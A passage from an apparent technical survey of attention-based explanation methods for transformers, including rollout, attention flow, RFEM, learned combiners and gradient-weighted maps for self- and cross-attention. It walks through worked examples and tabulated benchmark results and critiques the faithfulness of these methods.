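Adding the identity and halving gives [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]] for the first layer and [[0.6, 0.4], [0.25, 0.75]] for the second. The first position in the top layer takes 0.6 from the first position below it and 0.4 from the second. Its score for the first input token is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47, and its score for the second is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.53. Each product corresponds to one path through the network, and the sum covers all the paths that end at the same token. Rollout scores the two tokens almost equally, whereas the top layer's raw weights for this position are 0.2 and 0.8, so a heat map of that layer would show the second token four times as bright as the first.

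### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same adjusted matrices but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that can pass along that connection. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen position in the top layer. This is the largest amount that can pass through the network between them if no connection exceeds its capacity and everything that enters a node in between also leaves it.

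A path can carry only as much as its narrowest connection. In the example, the paths to the first input token carry min(0.6, 0.75) + min(0.4, 0.05) = 0.65, and those to the second carry min(0.6, 0.25) + min(0.4, 0.95) = 0.65. The two scores are equal and add up to 1.3, because the method computes each one separately, with the full capacity of every connection available. In deeper networks, paths to the same token can also share connections, so computing a score requires a maximum-flow algorithm instead of simple addition.

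That makes attention flow slow to compute. For a model with d layers and a text of n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give computation proportional to d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. A text ten times as long takes about 100 times as much computation with rollout and 10,000 times as much with flow. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for this reason, although *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) has since based attribution on maximum flow again.

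### The original tests

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed, a form of leave-one-out score. They then computed rank correlations between these scores and the attention scores of the classification token, an extra token whose final vector the model uses to predict the class. They also computed rank correlations between the attention scores and input gradients. The table gives the average correlations for 2,000 sentences.

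| Scores | Replacement, layer 1 | Replacement, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agreed with the replacement scores much better than raw attention did. But the raw weights of the first layer, which do refer to input tokens, agreed almost as well as rollout through all six layers. Most of the improvement over the last layer's raw attention therefore didn't require combining layers.

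The first-layer results also show how easily these correlations change. The correlation with the replacement scores falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout, although in that layer the two differ only in the residual term. In the classification token's row, this term raises the token's own score and leaves the order of all the others unchanged.

The advantage almost disappeared on a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews. Over 100 reviews, the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Chefer and colleagues objected that the original study compared rollout and flow only with raw attention and had no benchmark in which the relevant tokens were known independently of the model. Neely and colleagues found that established explanation methods disagree with one another, which also weakens a test based on gradients.

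### Whether attention flows are Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) gave a theoretical argument for attention flow in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. Shapley values, from game theory, divide a payoff among players according to what each adds on average. They are the only division that gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, gives equal shares to players who always add the same amount, and makes a player's share of combined games the sum of their shares in each game. If attention flows were Shapley values, they would have these properties too.

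The proof requires that the players all be tokens in one layer and that the payoff be the total flow through the network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute the maximum flow once, for the whole network, and then block some of the tokens. Blocking a token removes exactly its own flow, whichever others are already blocked. Each token therefore adds the same amount to every group, so its average contribution over groups equals its flow. This fails when the players are in different layers, because blocking a token in one layer changes the flow through the next.

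Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, replied that tokens in the same layer can still compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the two-token example, either input token can carry 0.65 alone, but together they carry 1, so each adds only 0.35 once the other is present. The Shapley value of each token is the average of 0.65 and 0.35, which is 0.5. A single run of a maximum-flow algorithm may not find this equal split, because it can send anything from 0.35 to 0.65 through the first token and the rest through the second without changing the total. The rollout scores, 0.47 and 0.53, are one such split.

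Metzger and colleagues instead run the algorithm separately for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' results. The flows are then Shapley values, but they call this correspondence trivial because any list of scores, including raw attention and rollout, becomes Shapley values under this definition. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued that neither of these could be Shapley values, but their proof assumes that the attention paid to an absent token passes to the other tokens.

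The larger difficulty is the payoff function, which assigns a value to each group. Sarpong and Commey describe it as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley attribution. The standard choices all depend on the model's output when some features are missing, but attention flow doesn't use the output. When all the flow goes to a single token, such as the classification token, the total is always 1 because the weights in each row add up to 1. The total can't reflect the model's confidence in that case, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say it does. A fair division of that total can't show which words raised the probability of an answer.

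### What rollout assumes

Several assumptions let rollout work from the attention matrices alone. Two of these assumptions are enough to reverse the ranking in the example.

| Scores for the first position in the top layer | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights of the top layer | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Rollout without an idle head | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Rollout with a residual share of 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

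The third row drops the assumption that all heads matter equally. The top layer's weights of 0.2 and 0.8 could be the average of one head with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and another with weights of 0 and 1. If the second head's output is negligible, it makes sense to leave that head out, and the first token then gets the higher score, which can't be seen from the average alone.

The fourth row changes the residual share, which is the fraction of a vector that comes from the position's old vector. Rollout always assumes that this share is half and that attention supplies the other half. The true share depends on the lengths of the vectors. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* found that in models like BERT, well under half of the vector comes from other positions. If the old vector supplies four-fifths at each layer, the first token scores three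 times as much as the second.

In deep models, rollout also makes positions look alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, explain this with a standard result about matrices whose rows add up to one. They measure how far apart the two most different rows of such a matrix are, from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no overlap. Multiplying two of these matrices gives a matrix whose value is at most the first value times the second, so adding a layer never increases the value. In the two-token example, the adjusted layers have values of 0.7 and 0.35, and rollout has 0.245.

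Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, and averaged the rollout matrices over the test set. The value was 0.17 with three layers, 0.00076 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty. Every position in the deeper models therefore had practically the same rollout scores, although predictions were about equally accurate at all depths. Training did affect these shared scores, which were further from uniform in trained models than in untrained ones. But their complete rankings agreed only weakly with those from a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, and the rollout scores varied more between training runs than the gradient-based ones. The paper presents rollout as a description of how attention spreads information and explicitly not as a faithful attribution.

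The averaging causes a different problem in models that generate text, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a model has twelve layers and reads three tokens, each of which spreads its attention evenly over the positions it may use. Rollout then gives the first token 94% of the last position's score, whatever the words are, because the first token attends only to itself and so keeps any score that reaches it. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for it. Metzger and colleagues divide each flow by a factor that depends on position, chosen so that tokens would score equally if all the weights were equal. They also extend attention flow to encoder-decoder models by connecting the top of the encoder to every decoder layer and using the cross-attention weights as capacities. An attention sink on the first token makes the bias worse, and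 since rollout ignores value vectors, it can give the sink a high score even if the sink contributes almost nothing.

Rollout scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, "the article on NNP large systems", both rollout and flow highlight "article", which takes a singular verb, and "systems", which would suggest a plural one. The model correctly chose the singular verb. This helps explain why rollout did only slightly better than random scores in the violation test by Liu and colleagues.

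Rollout isn't class-specific either. Weighting each head by a gradient can address this, at the cost of a backward pass.

### Filtering the heads of a vision transformer

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, dropped the assumption that heads can be averaged. They applied their method, RFEM, to a vision transformer with twelve layers and twelve heads per layer. RFEM adds the identity matrix to each attention matrix, as rollout does, but multiplies the layers separately for each head number, so that the third head of one layer is followed by the third head of the next. This gives twelve matrices. In each, RFEM sets every entry of at least μ + Kσ to 1 and the rest to 0, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that matrix's entries. It then adds up the twelve filtered matrices, weighting each by its largest entry before filtering, and takes the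 classification token's row. Values of K between 0.5 and 1 worked best.

The filter removes heads' diffuse background attention, but pairing heads by number across layers is hard to justify because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Renumbering the heads, with the matching change to the model's weights, would change the RFEM map but not the model's predictions. Metzger and colleagues also caution that a head's task can be independent of the tasks of heads in earlier layers, though they found that heads with the same number often kept similar tasks.

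Ayyar and colleagues compared RFEM with rollout and four methods that also use gradients or propagate relevance back from the output. They tested the methods on ImageNet, a collection of Mexican buildings (MexCulture) and crowded everyday scenes (SALICON). On MexCulture, the area under the deletion curve was 0.323 for RFEM and 0.345 for rollout, where lower is better. The area under the insertion curve was 0.867 for RFEM and 0.848 for rollout, where higher is better. These differences are small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.17 for deletion. On SALICON, the two methods were nearly equal on both curves.

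The next table gives the area under the curve when the least relevant parts of the image are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant parts are removed first. Higher is better. AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Method | ImageNet | MexCulture | SALICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| RFEM | 8.05 | 0.64 | 0.075 |
| RFEM with class gradients | 8.33 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
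| AttnLRP | 8.69 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

RFEM beat rollout on all three datasets by this measure, and it took 0.012 seconds per image, against 0.09 for AttnLRP. Its maps also matched records of where people looked somewhat better than rollout's, which supports their plausibility. But the only methods tested that didn't use attention were two simple baselines, a random map and a spot in the centre of the image. The study therefore shows that filtering improves on rollout, but it can't show that attention would add anything to a good attribution method that doesn't use it.

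### Attention as the payoff of a game

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses attention to compute Shapley attributions. Ordinary Shapley attributions require running the model on many partly masked inputs. This method instead calculates the payoff of a group of tokens from attention, so it needs only one forward pass, plus one backward pass if gradients are included.

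The method first averages the attention matrices over all layers and heads to get a matrix M. The version with gradients multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, with negative gradients set to zero, before averaging. The method then defines a group's payoff in three ways: the sum of M's entries from the classification token to the group's members, the sum of the entries between members in both directions, or the sum of the larger of the two entries for each pair of members.

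Under the first definition, each token adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is its entry in M and the Shapley calculation is redundant. Under the second, the Shapley value divides each pair's total equally between the two tokens, apart from a correction for groups of one. The same equal division applies to the third, because the larger of each pair's two entries is fixed for a given text. Sampling is therefore unnecessary, although Eggen and colleagues write that the third definition has no such shortcut and estimate its Shapley values from 100 sampled groups on longer texts.

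They tested the scores on BERT models that classify film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and news articles (AG News). As a baseline, they used SHAP, a standard method that estimates Shapley values of the model's output without using attention weights. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better).

| Scores | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Classification token's attention | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
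| The same, multiplied by positive gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone did better than chance but clearly worse than SHAP. Attention combined with gradients matched SHAP on SST-2, beat it on IMDb and lost to it on AG News. But SHAP had better sufficiency on IMDb (0.179 against 0.208, where lower is better). On reviews of up to 15 tokens, where computing exact Shapley values of the model's output was feasible, those values scored 0.215 on comprehensiveness and attention with gradients scored 0.209.

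The practical benefit over SHAP is speed. The comparison did not include a gradient method that ignores attention, so it is less clear what attention contributes. Game theory also contributes little to the results, since the Shapley calculation does not change the best scores. The method averages layers without tracing positions back to the input, so it still assigns the contents of a deep hidden state to the token at that position.

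### Learning how to combine the weights

Rollout, RFEM and the Shapley versions all apply a fixed formula, whereas *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to score tokens from their attention weights. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 weights from BERT's last layer: one from the classification token to that token and one in the opposite direction, for each of the twelve heads. One hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a probability that the token is important. ExpNet has only 417 parameters, and BERT itself stays unchanged.

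The three tasks were sentiment (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain), and Mihaila always trained on two and tested on the third. The training labels mark the words that justify the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced these labels for two of the tasks, and people produced them for the other. People also annotated the test sets, and the F1 scores below measure overlap with those annotations.

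| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last layer's average attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Best of twelve established methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Trained on hidden states instead | 0.352 | 0.198 | 0.334 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 score on every task. Rollout did worse than random on sentiment, and all twelve established methods did worse than random on CoLA. Part of the gap arises because ExpNet could choose how many words to mark, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number per task (15 for CoLA). Many CoLA sentences are shorter than that, which may explain why the established methods all scored between 0.32 and 0.36. When Mihaila compared rankings instead, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than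 ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

The last row provides some evidence that attention is useful. A network trained on BERT's hidden states did worse than ExpNet on all three tasks, so the attention weights seem to contain patterns that carry over better from one task to another. But these patterns predict which words people would mark, so ExpNet's results are evidence of plausibility only. If BERT relied on a word that no annotator considered relevant, ExpNet's training would teach it to leave that word out.

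AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), has a more suitable target. It explains text generated by a language model, using each head's attention to the earlier tokens as a separate input. It learns a weight for each head from experiments that remove parts of the context and measure the effect on the model's output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that need many such removals for every new text, with much less computation. Here too, attention mainly saves computation, because the head weights come from the removal experiments.

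## Gradient-weighted attention maps for self-attention, cross-attention and encoder-decoder models

Unlike attention rollout, maps that combine attention with gradients can be class-specific. One chooses an output, such as the score for "dog", and computes how fast it would change if a particular attention weight increased. A gradient-weighted attention map multiplies each weight by this gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

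Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here A contains one layer's attention weights, ∇A contains the gradients of the chosen output with respect to those weights, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero.

In the three-word example for the one-layer classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, the output is f = Σ_t α_t s_t, so the gradient with respect to the weight α_t is the score s_t, and the map contains the positive contributions α_t s_t. To explain a negative verdict, we use −f as the output, which reverses the sign of every gradient.

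| Word | Attention weight α | Score s | Map for "positive" | Map for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | −4 | 0 | 0.80 |

The gradient-weighted maps highlight the second word for a positive verdict and the third for a negative one, whereas the raw weights highlight the first word in both cases.

In a deeper network, the gradient with respect to A_ij is g_i · v_j, where v_j is the value vector at position j and g_i is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the head's output at position i. The map therefore reflects the value vectors, which raw attention omits. It also reflects later layers, but only through their derivatives at the current input.

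### LRP scores weighted by gradients

The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues multiplied the gradients by relevance scores instead of attention weights. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a backward pass that divides the output score among each layer's inputs. For a transformer with B layers, numbered from the output down, the method computes

Ā_b = I + mean over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

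C = Ā₁ · Ā₂ · … · Ā_B

where R_b is the relevance that LRP assigns to the attention weights of layer b. The identity matrix I and the multiplication across layers follow rollout. For an image classifier, the classification token's row of C gives one score per patch.

Residual connections made the LRP scores unstable. If two vectors contribute 100 and −99 to a total of 1, the ordinary rule gives them relevance scores of 100 and −99, and such scores can grow uncontrollably. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two scores so that each lies between zero and the total, which gives 0.503 and 0.497 here. This keeps the scores bounded, but the vector that contributed −99 now has a positive score almost as large as the other's.

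LRP alone produced nearly the same map for every class, so the class-specific part comes from the gradient. Chefer and colleagues tested each component on ViT, an image classifier built from transformer layers, by removing the most relevant pixels first and measuring accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 17.0 for the full method, 18.2 without the gradient, 18.0 with only the last layer, and 27.3 with only a layer near the input. Most of the method's advantage therefore came from combining relevance and gradient in the last layer, and multiplying across all the layers improved the score by about one point.

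They also compared the maps with object masks on 4,276 ImageNet images. The mean overlap (the area shared by map and mask, divided by the area covered by either or both) was 62.0%, against 55.4% for rollout. On film reviews, the method's highest-scoring tokens matched the passages marked by human annotators more closely than the other methods' tokens did.

### Rules for self-attention and cross-attention

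The 2020 method covers only self-attention, and it needs a special implementation of every layer. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) replaced the LRP scores with the attention weights and added rules for cross-attention. Its method, which later papers call GAE or GenAtt, needs only the attention weights and gradients from each attention layer.

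For two sequences s and q, such as a question and an image, the method keeps a set of relevance matrices. R^ss describes how much the tokens of s draw on one another, and R^sq how much they draw on the tokens of q. Before the first attention layer, each token contains only its own information, so R^ss and R^qq are identity matrices, while R^sq and R^qs are zero. The method then goes through the attention layers from first to last and applies these updates:

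| Layer | Update | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention in s | R^ss ← R^ss + Ā R^ss | Adds what each token of s absorbs from other tokens of s |
| Self-attention in s | R^sq ← R^sq + Ā R^sq | Passes on what those tokens had already absorbed from q |
| Cross-attention from s to q | R^sq ← R^sq + (R̄^ss)ᵀ Ā R̄^qq | Adds what the tokens of s absorb from q |
| Cross-attention from s to q | R^ss ← R^ss + Ā R^qs | Adds information from s that returns by way of q |

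The self-attention update is the same as multiplying R^ss by I + Ā, so it works like rollout with gradient-weighted maps instead of averaged ones.

The bars in the third update mark normalised matrices. Without normalisation, the identity matrix would dominate R^ss and R^qq, because gradients usually make the entries of Ā small. To give equal weight to a token's own content and the context it has absorbed, Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity matrix, divide each row of the remainder by its sum and add the identity matrix back.

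The updates a model needs depend on how it combines its inputs. The table covers VisualBERT and LXMERT, which are question-answering models, and DETR, which finds objects in images.

| Model | Structure | Updates | Scores for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | Single stream: text and image form one sequence and use only self-attention | First self-attention update, on one matrix for all tokens | Classification token's row |
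| LXMERT | Two streams that exchange information by cross-attention | All four, in both directions | Classification token's rows of R^tt for text and R^ti for the image |
| DETR | Encoder-decoder | First self-attention update in the encoder, both in the decoder; first cross-attention update | Row of R^de for the chosen detection |

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder never attends to the decoder, so no information returns through the encoder and the last update in the list doesn't apply. Each detection has its own output score, so explaining another detection requires a new backward pass.

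### One decoder step

Suppose an encoder holds two image regions and a decoder holds one token. After the encoder's self-attention layers,

R^ee = [[1.3, 0.1], [0.2, 1.2]].

Subtracting the identity matrix leaves [[0.3, 0.1], [0.2, 0.2]]. Both rows add up to 0.4, so dividing by the row sums gives [[0.75, 0.25], [0.5, 0.5]]. Adding the identity matrix again gives

R̄^ee = [[1.75, 0.25], [0.5, 1.5]].

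For a single decoder token, the same procedure always gives 2, because the remainder divided by itself is 1 and the identity adds another 1. Let the gradient-weighted cross-attention be Ā = [0.3, 0.1]. The product Ā R̄^ee is

[0.3 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 0.5, 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.5] = [0.575, 0.225].

Multiplying by 2 gives R^de = [1.15, 0.45], since R^de started at zero. The first region receives 72% of the total, compared with 75% in Ā alone, because its vector also contains information from the second region. If the next decoder layer's self-attention has Ā = 0.2, the scores become 1.2 times as large, [1.38, 0.54].

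The normalisation discards the amount of mixing. If R^ee had been [[1.0003, 0.0001], [0.0002, 1.0002]], the encoder would have mixed the regions a thousand times less by this measure, but R̄^ee and the final scores would be the same.

When there are several decoder tokens, the transpose in the cross-attention update also matters. It makes row i collect what was read by the positions that had drawn on token i. In the self-attention update of R^sq, row i instead collects what had reached the positions that token i draws on. Chefer and colleagues explain why they multiply by the self-attention matrices but not why they transpose one of them.

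### Tests on image classification and visual questions

On ViT, the general method differs from the 2020 method only in using attention weights instead of LRP scores. Both papers masked pixels of the ImageNet validation images in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve as a percentage. Some methods can explain either the predicted class or the true class.

| Method | Least relevant first: predicted / true class (higher is better) | Most relevant first: predicted / true class (lower is better) |
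|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Grad-CAM on last-layer attention | 41.52 / 42.02 | 34.06 / 33.56 |
| LRP scores × gradient (2020) | 54.16 / 55.04 | 17.03 / 16.04 |
| Attention × gradient (2021) | 54.61 / 55.67 | 17.32 / 16.72 |

Dropping LRP slightly improved one measure and slightly worsened the other. Maps for the true class scored better than maps for the predicted class, which Chefer and colleagues take as evidence that the maps are class-specific. The gain is small partly because the two classes are the same whenever the model predicts correctly.

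The visual question answering tests used 10,000 random validation samples and removed tokens from either the image or the question, leaving the other input intact. On VisualBERT, which has only self-attention, the general method performed about as well as the 2020 method, and in some cases better. The table shows the results for LXMERT.

| Method | Image, least relevant first | Image, most relevant first | Question, least relevant first | Question, most relevant first |
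|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| LRP scores × gradient (2020) | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| General method | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| General method with LRP scores | 62.41 | 51.10 | 48.25 | 21.68 |

The question scores depend mainly on self-attention, and the last three rows are almost equal. The new cross-attention rules affect the image scores, which improve consistently but modestly. The image test can also show only small differences between methods, because LXMERT can answer many questions without the image.

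No earlier method handled cross-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted the baselines. For image scores, their versions of rollout and the 2020 method use only the last cross-attention map. The results therefore show that it helps to follow cross-attention through all the layers, but they don't show how the new method compares with alternatives designed for this task.

### Object detection and segmentation

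The largest improvement was on DETR. This model is trained only to draw boxes around objects and name them, but the test used its explanations as segmentation masks. Chefer and colleagues took the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and kept detections with a probability above 50%. An automatic threshold divided each detection's relevance map into object and background. They measured average precision, which is higher when more of the masks overlap sufficiently with the true objects.

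| Method | All objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| LRP scores × gradient (2020) | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| General method | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 |

These scores depend on a lenient criterion. The researchers lowered the minimum overlap from the usual 0.5 to 0.2 and did not report results for small objects separately. They explain that relevance maps often have holes and that a mask can't be better than the box it explains. With a stricter threshold, the baselines barely beat chance, and the general method scored only two to three times the chance level.

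Even a good segmentation score would be weak evidence of faithfulness. DETR may recognise a cat from its head and tail, in which case a faithful map would highlight those parts and score worse than a map that covers the whole cat. Chefer and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it was unclear whether an explanation should cover the whole object or only the places that decide the class. They chose to aim for better results on accepted benchmarks. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* points out that a faithful map may reveal a shortcut people don't want the model to use.

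The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only the predicted box, such as an oval drawn inside it. This would show how much of the score comes from knowing roughly where the object is. Such simple baselines can score well. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) report in *HiLRP* that, on datasets with large, centred objects, a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image beat most real attribution methods on average precision. The spot also did about as well as possible on the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest point falls on the object.

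### What multiplying the layers adds

The general method multiplies maps across layers to trace information back to the input tokens. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that these products contribute almost nothing in ViT. With three self-attention layers, the method computes

(I + Ā₃)(I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁) = I + (Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₃) + products of two or three maps.

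The identity matrix doesn't affect the patch scores in the classification token's row. If the maps' entries are small, their products are much smaller, and the explanation is close to the sum of the layers' maps.

Cui and Fan measured the entries on 5,000 ImageNet images. The mean entry was 0.00002, and only 1,066 of more than 2.3 billion were 0.1 or higher. When they ranked patches by the plain sum instead, the removal test gave nearly identical results.

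The plain sum shows the classification token's attention to each position at each layer, weighted by the gradient. It leaves out attention between patches, so it ignores context mixing, the problem rollout was designed to solve. The method still did well in the removal tests, which suggests either that the deeper states in ViT keep much of their own patch's information or that these tests don't detect the error.

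Cui and Fan also object that the products have no clear meaning. In a simplified linear model, the entries of a gradient-weighted map are shares of the output. If the output is in metres, so are the entries, but a product of two maps is in square metres, so adding the two makes no sense. The choice of units can also change the ranking. Suppose patch A scores 0.30 from single layers and 0.10 from products of two layers, and patch B scores 0.35 and 0.02. A ranks first, with a total of 0.40 to B's 0.37. Dividing the model's output by ten makes the single-layer terms ten times smaller and the products a hundred times smaller. B then ranks first, with 0.0352 to A's 0.0310, although the model's decisions are unchanged. Such a change is unlikely in ViT because the entries are small, but Cui and Fan constructed an example with large inputs in which the products dominate.

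Their analysis doesn't fully carry over to cross-attention. They found small entries in LXMERT and DETR as well, with means of 0.00018 and 0.000003. But the normalised matrices in the cross-attention update have rows that add up to 2, however small the original entries were. They also have no units, so multiplying by them leaves the units of Ā unchanged. The ablations by Chefer and colleagues show that this part of the method does affect the results:

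| Version of the general method | DETR, average precision | LXMERT image, least relevant first | LXMERT image, most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.1 | 63.24 | 51.10 |
| No normalisation | 11.7 | 62.49 | 50.60 |
| Cross-attention update without self-attention matrices | 11.5 | 62.18 | 50.57 |
| Each update replaces the old matrix instead of adding to it | 0.1 | 60.41 | 60.40 |

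Normalisation helps on DETR. On LXMERT, it improves one measure and slightly worsens the other, for which lower is better. Chefer and colleagues suggest that encoder context matters less in LXMERT because the model receives only 36 separate image regions. The segmentation test may also favour normalisation for a reason unrelated to faithfulness, because spreading relevance to neighbouring regions can make a mask more complete.

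The last row of the table fits Cui and Fan's argument. When the updates no longer add to the old matrices, mainly products remain. The results on LXMERT then no longer depend on whether the most or the least relevant tokens are removed first, as would happen if the ranking contained no information.

### Negative evidence and local slopes

Setting negative products to zero removes evidence against the chosen output. In the three-word example, the map for "positive" gives both the first and third words a score of 0, although one is neutral and the other is the reason the review is negative. The method also sets negative products to zero before averaging across heads, which can inflate a token's score. If two heads give a token products of 0.4 and −0.4, their average is 0, but the method averages 0.4 and 0 and assigns the token 0.2.

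A positive product doesn't guarantee that a token raises the output, either. If three tokens have equal attention weights and scores of 1, 2 and 3, the output is 2 and all three products are positive. Removing the first token moves its weight to the other two and raises the output to 2.5. The gradient doesn't capture this effect because it measures how the output changes when one attention weight changes and the others stay fixed.

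Despite these problems, gradient-weighted attention identifies supporting tokens much better than attention alone. In the violation test by Liu and colleagues, the general method had the fewest violations on transformers, and the 2020 method had the second fewest.

*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) keeps both supporting and opposing evidence. Its faithfulness score on ImageNet, the difference in area between the two removal curves, was 0.382, against 0.369 for the best earlier method in the comparison and 0.269 for rollout. The gain over the best earlier method came entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first (0.548 against 0.530). The new method did slightly worse when the most important patches were removed first (0.165 against 0.161, where lower is better). This pattern makes sense because a map that keeps negative scores can rank opposing patches below neutral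 ones.

The frequent criticism that attention-based methods ignore value vectors and feed-forward blocks is only partly true of gradient-weighted maps. Both affect the gradient, but the relevance matrices have no update for the feed-forward block, as if the block left the mix of information at each position unchanged. A gradient also describes only small changes, so, like DecompX, it gives tokens no credit for switching off a feed-forward unit. Cui and Fan note that the method therefore violates sensitivity, the requirement that an input receive a non-zero score if changing it alone from a reference value changes the output.

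Cui and Fan propose summing the integrated-gradients scores for each patch's hidden state across all layers. Integrated gradients handles flat slopes better because it doesn't rely on the slope at a single point. But the sum still credits each deep hidden state to the patch at its own position. Cui and Fan also did not compare the method with others in removal tests, because they consider those tests flawed.

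### Weighting the residual connection

The general method adds the old relevance matrix and the new contribution without asking how much each matters to the output. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, give them separate weights:

R ← αR + βĀR, with β = 1 − α.

Here R describes the tokens before attention and ĀR describes what attention adds. To find α, the method multiplies the vectors before attention by their gradients, does the same for the vectors after attention, and keeps only positive products. It then divides the first result by the sum of the two and averages this share over the layer. If R gives a token's relevance as (1, 0), ĀR gives (0.25, 0.75) and α is 0.8, the weighted sum is (0.85, 0.15). Equal weights would give (0.625, 0.375). Calculating α avoids rollout's weak assumption that the residual connection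 always supplies half of each vector.

Huang and colleagues also scale each row of Ā to sum to one, so the products between layers no longer vanish. But scaling removes the information about which layers had large gradients, and only β can restore some of it. Each layer has a single β, so a token that attention changed completely gets the same weighting as one it barely changed.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on single-stream and two-stream versions of a model they built from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders. On 10,000 visual questions, the adaptive weights gave better removal curves for text than equal weights. The method outperformed rollout on images and the general method on text, but they did not claim an advantage over the general method on images. The method also takes more computation.

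One attempt to explain whole image captions combined the maps for individual words, giving more weight to words whose removal lowered the caption's quality score. This worked no better than a simple average of the maps.

### Comparisons since 2025

Researchers have applied the general method to ultrasound scans, gene sequencing data and detectors of faked speech, among other things. Recent comparisons only partly show how well it works. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight image models, including rollout and a newer form of LRP but neither method by Chefer and colleagues. They found that a common measure of faithfulness barely distinguished the methods, and that high scores for locating objects within boxes often disappeared when they used exact object masks. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the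 Multimodal Maze*, reviewed studies published between 2020 and early 2024 and found that most of them used no consistent procedure to evaluate explanations of multimodal models.

Eggen and colleagues' comparison with SHAP is more informative, because their best scores are, up to a constant factor, the plain sum that Cui and Fan found in ViT. Those scores were competitive with SHAP on text classification. If the products are as small in BERT as in ViT, the general method should do about as well.

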